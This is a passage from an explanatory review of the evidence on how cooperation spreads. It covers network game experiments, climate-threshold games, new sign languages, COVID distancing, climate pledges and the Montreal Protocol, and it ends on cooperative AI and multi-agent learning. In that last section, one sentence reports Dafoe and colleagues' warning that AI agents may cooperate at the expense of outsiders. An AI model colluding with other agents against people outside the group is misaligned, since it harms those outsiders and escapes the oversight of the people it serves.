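Rand and colleagues recruited 1,163 people online for games of 15 rounds and tried every combination of two, four or six neighbours with a benefit of two, four or six times the cost of cooperating. In the second half of the game, cooperation remained stable where the benefit-to-cost ratio was greater than the number of neighbours. It kept falling in the other combinations, including those where the two were equal. Where cooperation lasted, cooperators had formed clusters, and defectors no longer earned significantly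 more than cooperators.

Most earlier experiments had not met the condition. Traulsen and colleagues, for example, used a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3 with four neighbours. The Spanish experiment did meet it. Players earned 7 each for mutual cooperation (*R*), 10 for defecting against a cooperator (*T*), and 0 for either cooperating with a defector (*S*) or mutual defection (*P*). These payoffs do not reduce to a simple benefit and cost, so the equivalent of *b*/*c* is (*T* + *R* − *S* − *P*)/(*T* + *P* − *R* − *S*), which gives 17/3, or about 5.7.

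| Experiment | *b*/*c* or its equivalent | Neighbours | Ratio exceeds neighbours | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 3 | 4 | No | Fell |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, grid | 5.7 | 4 | Yes | Fell |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, uneven network | 5.7 | 3.1 on average | Yes | Fell |
| Rand and colleagues, students | 6 | 2 | Yes | Lasted |
| Rand and colleagues, online | 4 or 6 | 2 | Yes | Lasted |
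| Rand and colleagues, online | 6 | 4 | Yes | Lasted |
| Rand and colleagues, online, other six combinations | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6 | No | Fell |

Rand and colleagues offer two explanations for the conflicting result. First, the Spanish researchers ran each network only once. Players on the same network influence one another, so the 1,229 students yielded only two independent observations. Second, the students were 17 or 18 years old and may have experimented more than older players. A cooperator who switches to defection can break up a cluster. In the online games where cooperation lasted, cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched only 5.1% of the time. Even that rate raises the ratio needed with four neighbours from 4 to about 5. The ratio on the Spanish grid was 5.7, so cooperation there could withstand only a little more switching.

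Rand and colleagues' experiments are the better test of the rule, because they varied both the payoffs and the number of neighbours and repeated each combination four times. But their evidence covers only rings on which cooperators had two or four neighbours, and 15 rounds are few for judging whether cooperation is stable. The players may also have been cooperating as long as they didn't lose by it, without imitating anyone. This simpler rule would produce the same pattern, because one cooperating neighbour repays a player's whole cost when *b*/*c* is greater than *k*. For example, with a benefit of 60 points and a cost of 10 for each of four neighbours, a cooperator pays 40 points and gets 60 back from a single cooperating neighbour.

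### How people revise their choices

Traulsen and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to find out how people choose. In the first round after which players could compare results, 62% of choices matched the copy-the-best rule. That figure overstates how often players followed the rule, because a player choosing by coin toss would match it half the time. About 76% of choices would have to be random to produce the 38% that did not match. The mismatches declined by about 4% per round, which leaves about 30% of choices random by round 25.

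People in the experiment often switched even when all four neighbours were doing the same as they were, cooperators 28% of the time and defectors 25%. Most models of cooperation assume that such unprompted changes are rare. A simulation that combined copy-the-best with the observed amount of randomness reproduced the decline in cooperation and showed almost no effect of the network.

Copy-the-best may also fit the data even if players were not imitating their neighbours. The highest earner in a neighbourhood was usually a defector, so copying the best mostly meant defecting, and players who gave up on cooperation out of disappointment would look like imitators. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, analysed the decisions of the same number of players in the same two set-ups. They found that people revised their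 choices in similar ways whether or not their neighbours changed, but did not follow the rules that produce cooperation in simulations.

The Spanish data point to a different rule. Neighbours' choices helped to predict what a player did next, but neighbours' earnings did not, even though players could see them. A player who had just cooperated was more likely to do so again if many neighbours had cooperated. A player who had just defected showed no such response and, if anything, became less likely to cooperate when more neighbours did. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues call these players moody conditional cooperators. Other players cooperated or defected most of the time, whatever their neighbours did.

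If people follow this rule, clusters of cooperators cannot spread through their success. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012), by some of the same researchers, gave simulated agents the behaviour observed in experiments. The agents cooperated as much on very different networks as in a population where everyone meets everyone. The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* concludes that whether networks help or hinder cooperation depends on how people update their behaviour.

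People seem to be closer to best response in coordination games. In a laboratory coordination game on networks, Michael Mäs and Heinrich Nax (2016) found that 96% of decisions were best responses to what the neighbours had just done. People deviated less often when deviating would have lowered their payoff more, as in Lawrence Blume's model. In Centola and colleagues' naming experiment, a model in which people best-responded to a memory of nine to 13 rounds correctly predicted 80% of choices.

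This evidence weakens the hope that imitation will lead populations to the better convention. In the models, copy-the-best can favour the better convention, while best response favours the safer one. The experiments do not rule out copying, however. Centola and colleagues' participants couldn't see how well other people were doing, so they couldn't tell which strangers were worth copying. A fair test would use a game where one convention is better and the other safer, and would show participants what people beyond their own partners earn.

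### Choosing partners and punishing free-riders

Cooperation lasts longer when people can choose whom they deal with. *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) reports an experiment in which players could break links with defectors and form new ones with cooperators. Cooperation stayed high when players could do this often, but declined when they could do it rarely or not at all.

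*Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (2023) tested whether an adviser could improve on people's own choice of partners. Cooperation averaged 69.5% at the start. On fixed networks, it fell to 42.8% by round 15. When players received random suggestions about which links to make or break, it ended at 57.0%. A program trained to make better suggestions raised it to 77.7%. Players could refuse the suggestions, but the program saw the whole network, so its success is evidence for central guidance rather than for local learning.

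Punishment is another remedy, and groups can learn to use it better over time. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, had groups of ten undergraduates play a game in which contributions benefit the whole group. For ten rounds, members could exchange messages and pay to punish free-riders. Punishment worked better when more people joined in. Each group then either passed on written advice to the next group or had some of its members stay on to join it. Successive groups became better at coordinating their punishment. They had begun to build an institution of their own, but the researchers had supplied the means to communicate and punish.

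### Reaching a shared target

Manfred Milinski and colleagues turned the climate problem into a laboratory game in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). They gave each of 180 students €40 and divided them into groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account. If the group paid in €120 by the end, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, everyone lost it with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the game.

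A student who paid an equal share ended up with €20 if the group succeeded. Someone who paid nothing kept €40 but, if the group failed, might lose it all. The table compares the average result of paying nothing in a failed group with what the groups did:

| Risk of losing everything after failure | Average left for someone who paid nothing | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
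| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Half of the high-risk groups missed the target, mostly by a small amount, even though missing it meant they would almost certainly lose everything. Each group had only six members, who could all see one another's payments after every round. Countries know more about one another than the agents in most models of local learning do, but rarely as much as these students did.

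Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues added inequality and communication in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change in a public goods game* (2011). They used the same target with a 50% risk and 240 students. They fixed the first three rounds so that each group had paid €36 by the end of them. In equal groups, everyone had paid the same amount. In unequal groups, three members had paid nothing and still had €40, while the other three had €28 left.

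Five of ten equal groups reached the target, but only two of ten unequal groups did. When members could make non-binding announcements of how much they intended to pay, seven equal groups and six unequal ones succeeded. With ten groups in each version, chance could explain a difference of three. In successful unequal groups, though, richer members tended to make up for their advantage by paying more in the later rounds, and the announcements let them show early that they would do so.

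In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had 400 students play a game in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Each contributed chip returned €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group contributed too few chips, a catastrophe cost each member €15. Before contributing, members could propose a target and make pledges, but these weren't binding.

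Most groups avoided the catastrophe when they knew that they needed 150 chips. If each member gives 15, the cost is €6 per person, much less than the €15 each would lose in the catastrophe. If the others have given 135, the last member's 15 chips decide whether the group reaches 150, so nobody gains by holding back. Uncertainty about how much the catastrophe would cost made little difference.

When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, nearly every group gave so little that the catastrophe was certain or almost certain. Within that range, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each member. With the €0.05 return, each of the ten members gains €0.20, or €2 in total, but the giver pays €1 for an expensive chip. The uncertainty had turned a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma, and pledges were no longer credible.

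In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range in which the threshold could lie. Groups often succeeded once the range was narrow enough, but modestly reducing a large uncertainty did not help. Better climate science could therefore make cooperation easier only if it located a dangerous threshold quite precisely.

### Small sums and short sessions

These experiments involved groups of tens or at most hundreds of people, who usually played for about an hour and earned the price of a few meals. Rand and colleagues cite two replications in which online participants playing for about a tenth of the usual stakes behaved much like people in a laboratory. But we can learn little from stakes of a few cents to a few dollars about decisions such as closing a coal mine, where the losses are large and fall on people who can organise against the decision.

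The timescales of these experiments are harder to apply to global problems. Centola and Baronchelli's players agreed on a name after about 20 rounds, which can pass in minutes. If governments reconsider a policy once a year, 20 rounds take 20 years, and an epidemic will be over long before then. Players also started most games without an established behaviour to replace, unlike countries that have to give up fossil fuels.

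Failures in these games are more informative about global problems than successes are. The players knew the rules, saw the results at once and faced no lobbyists. If six students who can see each other's payments often miss a target they need to reach, there is little reason to expect groups to do better in less favourable conditions. But a laboratory also removes things that help people cooperate outside it, such as reputations, laws and the prospect of dealing with the same people for decades, so failure among strangers in an hour doesn't prove that neighbours or governments will fail too.

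## Evidence from epidemics, climate action and new languages

People in real populations have more time and more to lose than participants in an experiment. But nobody assigns them to networks at random, so it is harder to tell what caused an outcome. The clearest success for local learning comes from deaf people who had no shared language and created one.

### Languages that began within living memory

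Before the 1970s, most deaf people in Nicaragua stayed at home and rarely met one another. Many made up signs to use with their families, but these home signs varied widely and no shared language formed. In 1977 an expanded school for special education opened in Managua, and a vocational school followed in 1981. About 50 deaf students enrolled at first, and more than 200 had enrolled by 1981. *Children creating core properties of language* (Senghas, Kita and Özyürek, 2004) reports that the teachers taught in Spanish, with little success, while the students developed signs for talking to each other in school and at weekends. Just over 25 years later, about 800 people used Nicaraguan Sign Language.

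The language gained structure as younger children learned it. Senghas and colleagues asked 30 deaf signers to retell a cartoon and looked at how they described movements such as rolling down a hill. A hearing person who gestures while speaking usually rolls a hand and lowers it at the same time. A signer can instead make one sign for rolling and another for descending.

| Group | Manner and direction in a single movement | Manner and direction in separate signs |
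|---|---|---|
| Hearing people's gestures | 100% | 0% |
| Joined the signing community before 1984 | 73% | 27% |
| Joined from 1984 to 1993 | 32% | 78% |
| Joined after 1993 | 38% | 73% |

Some descriptions used both methods, so the last two rows add up to more than 100%. Separate signs are useful because people can recombine them to describe new events. Simon Kirby's iterated learning models produce a similar change over many generations of learners, but in Managua the second wave of children made most of the change, and those who had started earlier never fully adopted it. Twenty-five years after the language began, its users understood one another but still signed differently depending on when they had learned.

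Another new language, a sign language, arose in Al-Sayyid, a Bedouin community of about 3,500 people in the Negev desert, where about 150 people have been born deaf over three generations. Many hearing relatives sign too. For *The emergence of grammar*, Sandler, Meir and colleagues (2005) recorded eight second-generation signers when the language was about 70 years old. The signers put the verb last in 136 of 158 clauses, as in "woman apple give". The local Arabic dialect and Hebrew both put the verb before the object, so the signers had not borrowed this order. Seven of the eight clearly preferred to put the verb last, while the youngest used other orders slightly more often.

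Other parts of the grammar took much longer. Wendy Sandler later wrote in *The Body as Evidence for the Nature of Language* (2018) that her team had wrongly expected complex structure to appear very quickly. *Referential shift in Nicaraguan Sign Language* adds that Al-Sayyid signers had not developed a way of using the space around them to show who does what to whom. Their community has about a tenth as many deaf signers as Nicaragua's, and people who know the same families and events may need less grammar to understand each other.

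In both places, people settled on a working language that nobody designed, and it was far better than the home signs it replaced. But contact was essential, and in Nicaragua people met at schools that the authorities had opened for another purpose. It is also unclear how often such attempts fail. *Birth of a Language in the Backlands of Brazil* (2025) notes that linguists have reported many more village sign languages in recent years, but they would have no language to report if a group never settled on shared signs.

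### Replacing an established word or spelling

Creating a convention where none exists is easier than replacing one. In *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language*, Amato, Lacasa and colleagues (2018) measured how fast conventions are replaced with and without an authority. They traced 2,541 changes in English and Spanish words, spellings and verb forms through about five million texts from 1800 to 2008. The Royal Spanish Academy ordered 23 of the changes, such as *cuando* for *quando* ("when"). American dictionaries promoted 900 others, such as "center" for "centre". The rest, including "garbage" for "rubbish" in American books, spread without an authority favoring either form.

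Changes ordered by the academy were abrupt. The transition took about as long after the 1815 reform as after the 1954 reform, although the later sample contained almost 50 times as many books. Changes promoted by dictionaries were smoother, and unregulated ones could take many decades.

Amato and colleagues explain these patterns with a model of authors. A share *c* of authors always use the same form. The others follow the institution with probability *γ*, and otherwise pick each form as often as it currently appears in print. If *n* is the new form's share this year and the committed authors support it, its share next year is

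(1 − *c*)(1 − *γ*)*n* + (1 − *c*)*γE* + *c*,

where *E* is 1 if the institution backs the new form and ½ if it is neutral. If the committed authors support the old form, the final *c* drops out. Authors who pick forms in proportion to their use leave the shares unchanged on average, so all movement comes from the institution and the committed authors.

The values that Amato and colleagues fitted to the data imply very different speeds. The last column shows how long each change would take to go from 50% to 80% of uses:

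| Change | Authors who follow the institution, *γ* | Committed authors, *c* | Years from 50% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spellings ordered by the Spanish academy | 20% | 0.6%, for the old form | 4 |
| American spellings in dictionaries | 2% | 0.3%, for the old form | 70 |
| *Sólo* for *solo* ("only") | 0.3% | 2%, for the new form | 50 |
| Spanish past subjunctive in *-ra* instead of *-se* | Almost none | 0.5%, for the new form | 180 |
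| American expressions instead of British ones | Almost none | 0.2%, for the new form | 460 |

*Sólo* moved faster than the dictionary spellings because, in the model, it had a relatively large group of loyal users. These included some academics, so an "unregulated" change can still involve campaigning. In the naming game, a committed minority of less than about 10% fails to convert the majority, but in the spelling model even 0.2% would eventually win because the other writers have no tendency to side with the majority.

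The comparison probably exaggerates what an academy can do. The new Spanish spellings already accounted for 42% of uses on average when the academy ordered them, so it was partly endorsing a change already under way. Publishers can also correct the spelling in every book they print, but nobody edits everyday speech. And since one spelling is about as good as another, the data show only that an authority speeds up agreement, not that it chooses better.

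### How much distancing people chose in 2020

In an epidemic, people have to change their behaviour quickly. In the first months of COVID-19 they did so within weeks, but governments issued orders at about the same time. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2021), Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson tried to separate the effect of the orders from people's voluntary changes, using phone records of visits to 2.25 million American businesses. They compared businesses in the same local economy but on different sides of a state or county border. For example, Illinois ordered its residents to stay at home while neighbouring Iowa did not.

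Visits fell by 60%, and legal orders explained only 7 percentage points of that fall. People had begun to stay away before the orders came, stayed away more where more deaths had been reported, and switched from crowded shops to quieter ones. When states lifted their orders, visits recovered only slightly. The orders did move customers from restaurants and bars to grocery shops.

Most of the distancing was therefore voluntary, which supports the prediction that people protect themselves without a rule when the danger is great enough. But not all of it was local learning, because people on both sides of a border saw the same national news and official death counts and could react to them without observing their neighbours.

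People who react to deaths also react late. Contreras and colleagues explain that if each case leads to *R* others, an outbreak grows by a factor of about *R*^*k* over *k* generations of infection. If *R* is 2.5, a generation lasts five days and people die about 20 days after infection, then four generations pass between infection and death. By the time the first deaths alarm the public, the outbreak is about 39 (2.5⁴) times as large as when those people caught the virus.

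### The cost of deciding separately

Goolsbee and Syverson's comparison probably understates what the orders achieved together, because one state's order can affect people in other states. David Holtz and colleagues measured such effects in *Interdependence and the cost of uncoordinated responses to COVID-19* (2020). They combined the dates of American stay-at-home orders with movement data from 27 million phones and friendship links among 220 million Facebook users. When a third of the states with the closest social and geographic ties to a state issued orders, movement in that state fell as much as it did after the state's own order.

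Because of these spillovers, a state bears the full economic cost of its order while other states receive part of the benefit. Holtz and colleagues put their spillover estimates into a model of state governments and found that the loss from separate decisions grows with the number of states that don't cooperate and with the strength of the ties between them. They measured the spillovers directly, but their estimate of the loss depends on the model.

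Nick Ruktanonchai and colleagues studied the same problem in *Assessing the impact of coordinated COVID-19 exit strategies across Europe* (2020). They used phone data to estimate travel between regions, then simulated what would happen as countries lifted their restrictions. In the simulations, the epidemic could return across Europe up to five weeks sooner if well-connected countries with strict measures lifted them too early. Countries needed half as many lockdowns to end community transmission if they imposed them at the same time.

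Synchronised lockdowns work better because infected travellers can't restart the epidemic in a country that has just reopened. A government that watches only its own case numbers has no reason to lock down when its neighbour does, so local learning would synchronise lockdowns only by chance. A joint schedule also requires some regions to close while they have few cases, a drawback the simulation doesn't include.

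### Measles vaccination

WHO's *Historic low in measles deaths, but immunization gaps threaten progress* (2026) estimates that 72,000 people died of measles in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2000. Yet nearly 10 million people caught it, according to Xinhua's *Why is measles making a global comeback?* (2026). Preventing outbreaks takes 95% vaccine coverage, but only 84% of children received a first dose and 77% a second. First-dose coverage was 86% before the COVID-19 pandemic, according to The Straits Times' *WHO sounds alarm as measles fight falters* (2026).

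In 2025, Canada lost its status as a country free of continuous measles transmission. Bolivia, Mexico and the United States followed in November 2026. Xinhua reports 73,000 infections in the Americas in 2025, eight times as many as in 2000.

The vaccination game predicts that self-interested parents will vaccinate slightly too few children to reach herd immunity, and coverage is in fact too low. This only weakly supports the game, because the game explains only refusal. Many of the 29 million children who missed a dose in 2025 live where clinics are scarce or where the pandemic interrupted routine vaccination. Refusal matters more in rich countries. In Gaines County, Texas, the centre of an outbreak with more than 700 cases in 2025, only about 82% of children starting school were vaccinated against measles, compared with about 94% across the state.

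Gaines County resembles the clusters of refusers in network models, but its low coverage doesn't prove that parents there copied one another. Many belong to a close-knit Mennonite community, so they may already have held similar views. Imitation didn't produce the high coverage elsewhere either. Public programmes pay for and deliver most childhood vaccines, and every American state requires them for school, though most allow exemptions for religious or personal reasons.

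### A pandemic treaty with a missing part

Governments have tried to replace separate decisions with agreed rules. Member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Assembly on 20 May 2025, according to WHO. The agreement is not yet in operation because members still disagree about an annex on sharing pathogens and the products that companies develop from them. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports that they have been negotiating the annex since July 2025.

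The dispute concerns a social dilemma. A country that quickly shares samples of a new virus helps everyone else develop tests and vaccines, but it may provoke travel bans and then be unable to buy the vaccine. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 because it learned that a company had used one to develop a vaccine that Indonesians were unlikely to be able to afford. African countries now insist that countries that give access to pathogens must also get a share of the benefits. Under their proposal, samples and data would stay with countries or regions, and manufacturers would have to sign a contract on benefits before using them.

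Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, reports that the September talks brought positions closer but no consensus, and that some delegations saw no reason to rush. After the November round, members recommitted to having the text ready for the May 2027 assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). That would be two years after the agreement and more than seven after COVID-19 appeared. Even then, at least 60 countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect, and it will not empower the WHO to order lockdowns or vaccinations. Negotiation can therefore also be too slow for an emergency, which is why governments want to finish before the next one.

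### Ostrom's case for many centres of decision

Elinor Ostrom offered an alternative to both a world treaty and unguided local learning. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she examined fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems that users had managed themselves, some for centuries. In Alanya, Turkey, about 100 fishers used to fight over the best spots. After about a decade of trial and error, they agreed to draw lots for spots each September and move one spot along every day, which gave everyone an equal chance at the good ones. Anyone who took someone else's spot would meet its rightful user that morning, so monitoring took almost no extra effort.

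Ostrom found that lasting arrangements usually met eight conditions:

1. It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what users take is in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The monitors are users or answer to users.
5. Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious violations.
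6. Users have a cheap and quick way to settle disputes.
7. Higher authorities respect the users' right to organise.
8. In large systems, small groups operate within larger ones.

In 2010, Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies of such arrangements and found broad support for these conditions. But the evidence comes mostly from comparing successful cases with failed ones, so it doesn't prove that a community could rescue its fishery by adopting the conditions.

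The atmosphere does not meet the first condition, because nobody can exclude a country from using it, and no group of users can monitor all the others. In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010), Ostrom argued that waiting for a single global solution wastes time, and that many centres of decision, from households and cities to states and groups of states, can act at once. She called such a system polycentric, but did not propose that villages could manage the climate as they manage a pasture.

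Ostrom gave two main reasons for acting locally on climate change. Many actions that cut emissions also bring local benefits, such as lower energy bills or cleaner air, so people have a reason to take them whatever others do. Many independent attempts also show which policies work, and people who see others doing their part are more willing to do theirs. She also listed weaknesses of this approach. A factory may move from a region with strict rules to one without them, local policies may contradict each other, and some people will still free-ride. Models of local sanctioning bodies support her preference for small units only when each group can protect itself from its own disaster.

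### Solar panels and the problem of proving influence

Rooftop solar is a form of climate action well suited to spreading from person to person, because panels are visible and save their owners money. Panels also cluster in neighbourhoods, but that alone is weak evidence that neighbours influence each other.

Suppose households don't influence each other's decisions to buy solar panels. On one street, 20% buy them because they are wealthy and have sunny roofs. On a second street of equal size, only 2% do. An owner's neighbour then has an 18% chance of owning panels, compared with 10% for a non-owner's neighbour. A researcher who knew only which households owned panels and which were neighbours would find that households next to an owner were almost twice as likely to own panels.

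Laws and news cause a similar problem. If a state announces a subsidy, thousands of people buy panels in the same months, and each purchase seems to result from earlier ones nearby. The economist Charles Manski called this the reflection problem in 1993, because an observer who sees a person and a mirror image moving together can't tell from the movement alone which causes which. Sinan Aral, Lev Muchnik and Arun Sundararajan (2009) followed the adoption of a mobile service among 27 million users of a messaging network and found that common methods overestimated influence by 300% to 700%, because friends resemble each other.

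In *Peer Effects in the Diffusion of Solar Photovoltaic Panels* (2012), Bryan Bollinger and Kenneth Gillingham used the delay between a household's decision to buy panels and their installation, usually several months, to help separate neighbours' influence from that of subsidies and advertising. A subsidy or advertisement affects decisions immediately, but neighbours can see the panels only after installation. In California, one more completed installation raised the probability of another adoption in the same postal area by 0.78 percentage points on average. In Connecticut, Marcello Graziano and Gillingham (2015) found that the effect weakened with distance and time since installation.

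Later research suggests that people respond more to what others do than to what they recommend. Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2018) studied a campaign in 58 Connecticut towns in which volunteers encouraged residents to install solar panels. Volunteers who had bought panels through the programme themselves recruited 63% more households than those who had not. The volunteers decided for themselves whether to buy, so enthusiasm could explain part of the difference. But in follow-up experiments, people were also more willing to buy panels when they heard that the organiser had bought them, because they inferred that the organiser really believed in solar power.

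These findings are good evidence that local influence speeds up the adoption of something already profitable. California and Connecticut both subsidised solar panels, so central policy helped create the financial benefit that neighbours noticed. The findings don't show whether people would copy a neighbour who accepted a loss for the climate.

### Pledges by cities, companies and countries

Cities and companies have made thousands of climate promises without a world authority requiring them to. Angel Hsu and colleagues (2020) examined 1,066 European cities that had joined the Covenant of Mayors, a voluntary climate programme, and found that about 60% were on track for their 2020 targets. In the United States, Samuel Markolf and colleagues (2020) found that only 45 of the 100 largest cities had both a target and an inventory to measure it against. About two-thirds of the cities whose progress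 they could assess were behind.

Companies' progress on emissions is often weaker than their targets and reports suggest. Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu (2025) tracked 1,041 companies with emissions targets for 2020. Nine per cent missed their targets, and another 31% stopped reporting on them. Hardly any that failed faced press coverage or any other visible penalty. Anders Bjørn and colleagues (2022) studied 115 companies that reported cutting the emissions from their purchased energy by 31% over four years. Much of the reported cut came from buying renewable energy certificates, which often don't lead to any additional clean power. Without the certificates, the cut was about 10%.

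Even an accurately reported cut in a city's emissions doesn't show that its climate pledge caused the cut. Cities that join a climate programme may have greener voters, and a national law that closes coal plants lowers emissions in every city, whether or not it made a pledge. A fair evaluation needs to compare these cities with similar ones that made no pledge, but those seldom publish comparable figures.

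The Paris Agreement of 2015 applies a similar approach to countries. Each country chooses its own emissions target, submits a new one every five years, and faces no penalty under the agreement for missing it. Governments negotiate in one place and publish their plans to everyone, so this is not local learning. But it is a large-scale test of whether visible, voluntary commitments are enough when no central body sets or enforces the cuts.

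The results so far fall well short of the emissions cuts needed, according to the latest Emissions Gap Report from the United Nations Environment Programme, summarised in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Global emissions were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about the same as in 2024. Warming will now exceed 1.5°C, the lower of the two Paris limits. To keep the overshoot small and return to 1.5°C by 2100, the world would have to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035. If countries fully delivered their current pledges, they would cut emissions by 11% to 15%.

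Emissions need to fall by 5.7% a year, and the pledges would cut them by 1.2% to 1.6% a year. According to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026), current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and the pledges would lower that to 2.6°C.

The leaders have had little effect on total emissions. According to UNEP's summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), 63 countries reduced their emissions over the past decade, by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion tonnes, four times as much. Every five years at the current level of emissions adds about 0.1°C to peak warming.

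According to the same summary, however, emissions grew by 0.8% a year over the past decade, less than half the earlier rate of 1.7%, and solar and wind power expanded faster than the most optimistic forecasts. It is hard to say how much of this the Paris pledges achieved. Solar power became cheap largely because governments such as Germany's subsidised demand and Chinese companies scaled up production, and both began doing so before the 2015 Paris Agreement.

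### What the Montreal Protocol achieved with enforced rules

The treaty that protects the ozone layer is the usual evidence that binding rules work better. In 1974, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays before the government banned most of them in 1978. But world production recovered as other uses grew. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later to phase them out. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and use of the substances the treaty controls has fallen by about 99%. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

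In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argued that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because it turned a social dilemma into a coordination game with a threshold. Members may not trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty. Suppose giving up CFCs costs a country 10, while staying outside costs it 25 in lost trade if all its trading partners have joined. If a share *p* of them has joined, staying outside costs 25*p*, so joining is cheaper once *p* exceeds 40%. The negotiators also made sure that early members would not act alone, by having the treaty take effect only after at least 11 countries that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. In 1990, rich members set up a fund to pay poorer ones for the cost of switching.

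Critics of the Paris approach want similar conditions for the climate. Peter Cramton, David MacKay, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft argued in *Global Carbon Pricing* (2017) that separate pledges encourage free-riding because no country's effort depends on anyone else's. They proposed a common carbon price that each country would accept only if the others did. William Nordhaus (2015) calculated that a "climate club" whose members charged modest tariffs on imports from outsiders could attract many countries and cut emissions substantially. In an experiment by Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2016), groups that had to review one another's pledges set higher targets and pledged more, but hardly contributed more.

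Defenders reply that governments have tried binding targets for the climate, too. Rich countries accepted them under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, but the United States never ratified the treaty, and Canada withdrew in 2011 when it was going to miss its target. Thomas Hale, in *Catalytic Cooperation* (2020), also disputes that climate action is mainly a prisoner's dilemma. He argues that countries differ in how much they want to act, and those that move first make technology cheaper for the rest, so cooperation can grow from a small start. The fall in the price of solar panels fits his account well, but steel, cement and aviation fit it less well because their clean options still usually cost more.

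CFCs were also easier to phase out than fossil fuels. A few dozen companies made them, substitutes soon became available, and the United States expected to gain from the phase-out even if it acted alone. Fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and a tariff high enough to change a large country's energy policy could start a trade war.

Charles Sabel and David Victor interpret the Montreal Protocol differently again in *Fixing the Climate* (2022). They point to the committees in which engineers from industry worked out, one use at a time, how to replace CFCs in refrigerators, foams and electronics. Where no substitute existed, the committees could recommend an exemption. In their account, nobody at the centre knew the answers in advance, so the experts had to find them through local trial and error, and the treaty's threat of a ban gave companies a reason to help.

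Enforcement also depended on monitoring the whole atmosphere. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although new production should have been close to zero. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and global emissions had fallen back by 2019. People living near the factories could not have noticed the damage, because CFC-11 has no smell at such concentrations and thins the ozone layer over the whole planet.

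## Experiments with reinforcement-learning agents

Software agents increasingly face the same problems as people. Self-driving cars share junctions and trading programs share markets, usually with no program in charge of the others. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Allan Dafoe and colleagues proposed a research programme on how machines could cooperate with each other and with people, and how AI could help people cooperate. They also warned that agents may cooperate at the expense of outsiders. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) describe cooperative AI as the study of how to design multi-agent systems that benefit the group as a whole.

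### Learning while others learn

A reinforcement-learning agent estimates how much each of its actions is worth, and these estimates stay reliable only if its surroundings stay the same. When several agents learn at once, each is part of the others' surroundings, so an agent's old estimates may be outdated because its partners have changed. In the coordination game, playing A earns 0.3 on average against a partner who plays A 30% of the time, and 0.9 once that partner plays A 90% of the time.

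In 1998, Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier studied this problem in games where both agents always receive the same reward. In one of them, A and C are equally good, but choosing A when the other chooses C is costly. With a penalty of 100, the rewards are:

| | The other plays A | The other plays B | The other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plays A** | 10 | 0 | −100 |
| **Plays B** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
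| **Plays C** | −100 | 0 | 10 |

If both agents start by choosing at random, A and C each yield −30 on average and B yields about 0.7, so both agents come to prefer B. Once each agent plays B 90% of the time and A and C 5% each, A yields −4.5 and B yields 1.8. Neither agent then has a reason to return to A, although they would earn 10 each if they both did. Any penalty above 8 makes B look best at the start.

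Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that learned a separate value for each pair of actions, so they could discover that A is worth 10 when both agents choose it. According to *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif and Atif, 2026), such agents often performed much like independent ones because they still averaged over what the partner might do.

### When independent learners coordinate

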